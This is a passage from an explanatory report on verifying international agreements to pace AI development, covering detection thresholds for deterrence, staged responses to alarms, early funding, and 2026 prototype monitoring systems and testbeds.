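If a violator would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter it. If the loss and gain are equal, the chance must be above 50%, and if the gain is four times the loss, above 80%. The required accuracy therefore depends on what governments would do to a violator and how much they think a secret model is worth. A potential violator will also base its decision on its own estimate of the sensor's accuracy, which may be lower than the verifier's.

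The verifier also has to reassure its own government. Suppose that government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. If a system that catches only 10% of cheats finds nothing, the government should still put the chance at about 18%. If the system catches 80% of cheats, the chance falls to about 5%. A weak system might deter a cautious rival but still leave the verifier's government afraid enough to start its own secret project.

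Panda and his co-author James McKeon argue that good verification requires avoiding worst-case thinking. They admit this is hard when the stakes are high, and note that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Worst-case thinking may also persist with AI if governments believe that one hidden training run could decide their security.

Panda and McKeon also warn AI researchers not to confuse the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civilian nuclear programmes with arms control between states. Arms-control checks have ranged from highly intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring of nuclear tests. They think the main obstacles have been political rather than technical. Governments would have to choose how intrusive AI sensors should be, and that choice would limit what the sensors could prove.

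Daley explains why a better sensor may not make agreement easier. The access that reassures one side may expose secrets that the other side needs in a crisis. Limiting access protects those secrets but leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis can increase both the chance of detecting a violation and the amount a rival learns from the same data.

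He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would have more warning of what the other was doing. A missed run would probably do less damage than under a ban, because neither side would have stopped its own work. Even this agreement depends on a shared interest, because a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to warn its rival.

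Whichever standard governments choose, they also have to decide how to respond to an alarm. False alarms could outnumber real ones, as in the earlier replay example, and a verifier that gets used to dismissing them may dismiss a real violation too.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to alarms in stages. The verifier could first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, demand more intrusive checks or ask the operator to pause the cluster. This would let a government use an imperfect sensor without treating every alarm as a violation. But the early stages have to be quick, because a three-month training run could finish while the two sides are still arguing.

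### Prototypes and promises by December 2026

Early funding was small for a system that might protect an international agreement. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in 2024 grants for FlexHEG, the proposal for secure monitors beside each chip, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware methods. Even with the full $10 million, the total would be only slightly more than the price of the 256-accelerator unit described earlier. By May 2026, the organisers of the AViD workshop were offering further grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field.

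Engineers had begun to build complete systems by mid-2026. The engineering firm Amodo reported in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it was building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, the method described earlier for comparing replayed answers. That August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) in TIME profiled a small group of engineers working on such technology.

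Lucid Computing was running a testbed with H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the protections, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes even unfavourable results. This independence should make a successful test much more persuasive than a company's own demonstration. Amodo reported no results from either project, so there was still little evidence of how a complete system would perform against a determined cheat.

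Checking AI models also has commercial uses, which may help pay for further development. A customer might want proof that an answer came from the model it paid for, and an AI company might want to know whether an insider has altered a model. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that can attribute outputs to a specific set of weights. Such a tool would help verify declared inference, but it wouldn't show that nobody was training a model in secret.

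On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Neither that request nor the funding of a red team commits a government to accepting sensors in its own data centres. Cankaya and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which the US vice president, JD Vance, said he didn't know whether the US should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause.

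David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, wrote in his summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools still weren't ready to deploy on 1 December 2026. He thought a treaty to pause training at that point would probably require shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Working sensors could let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

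Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment as a model for what governments could do next. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. For AI, two governments could install taps in a small data centre in each country and let each operator try to hide a harmless training run from the other country's inspectors.
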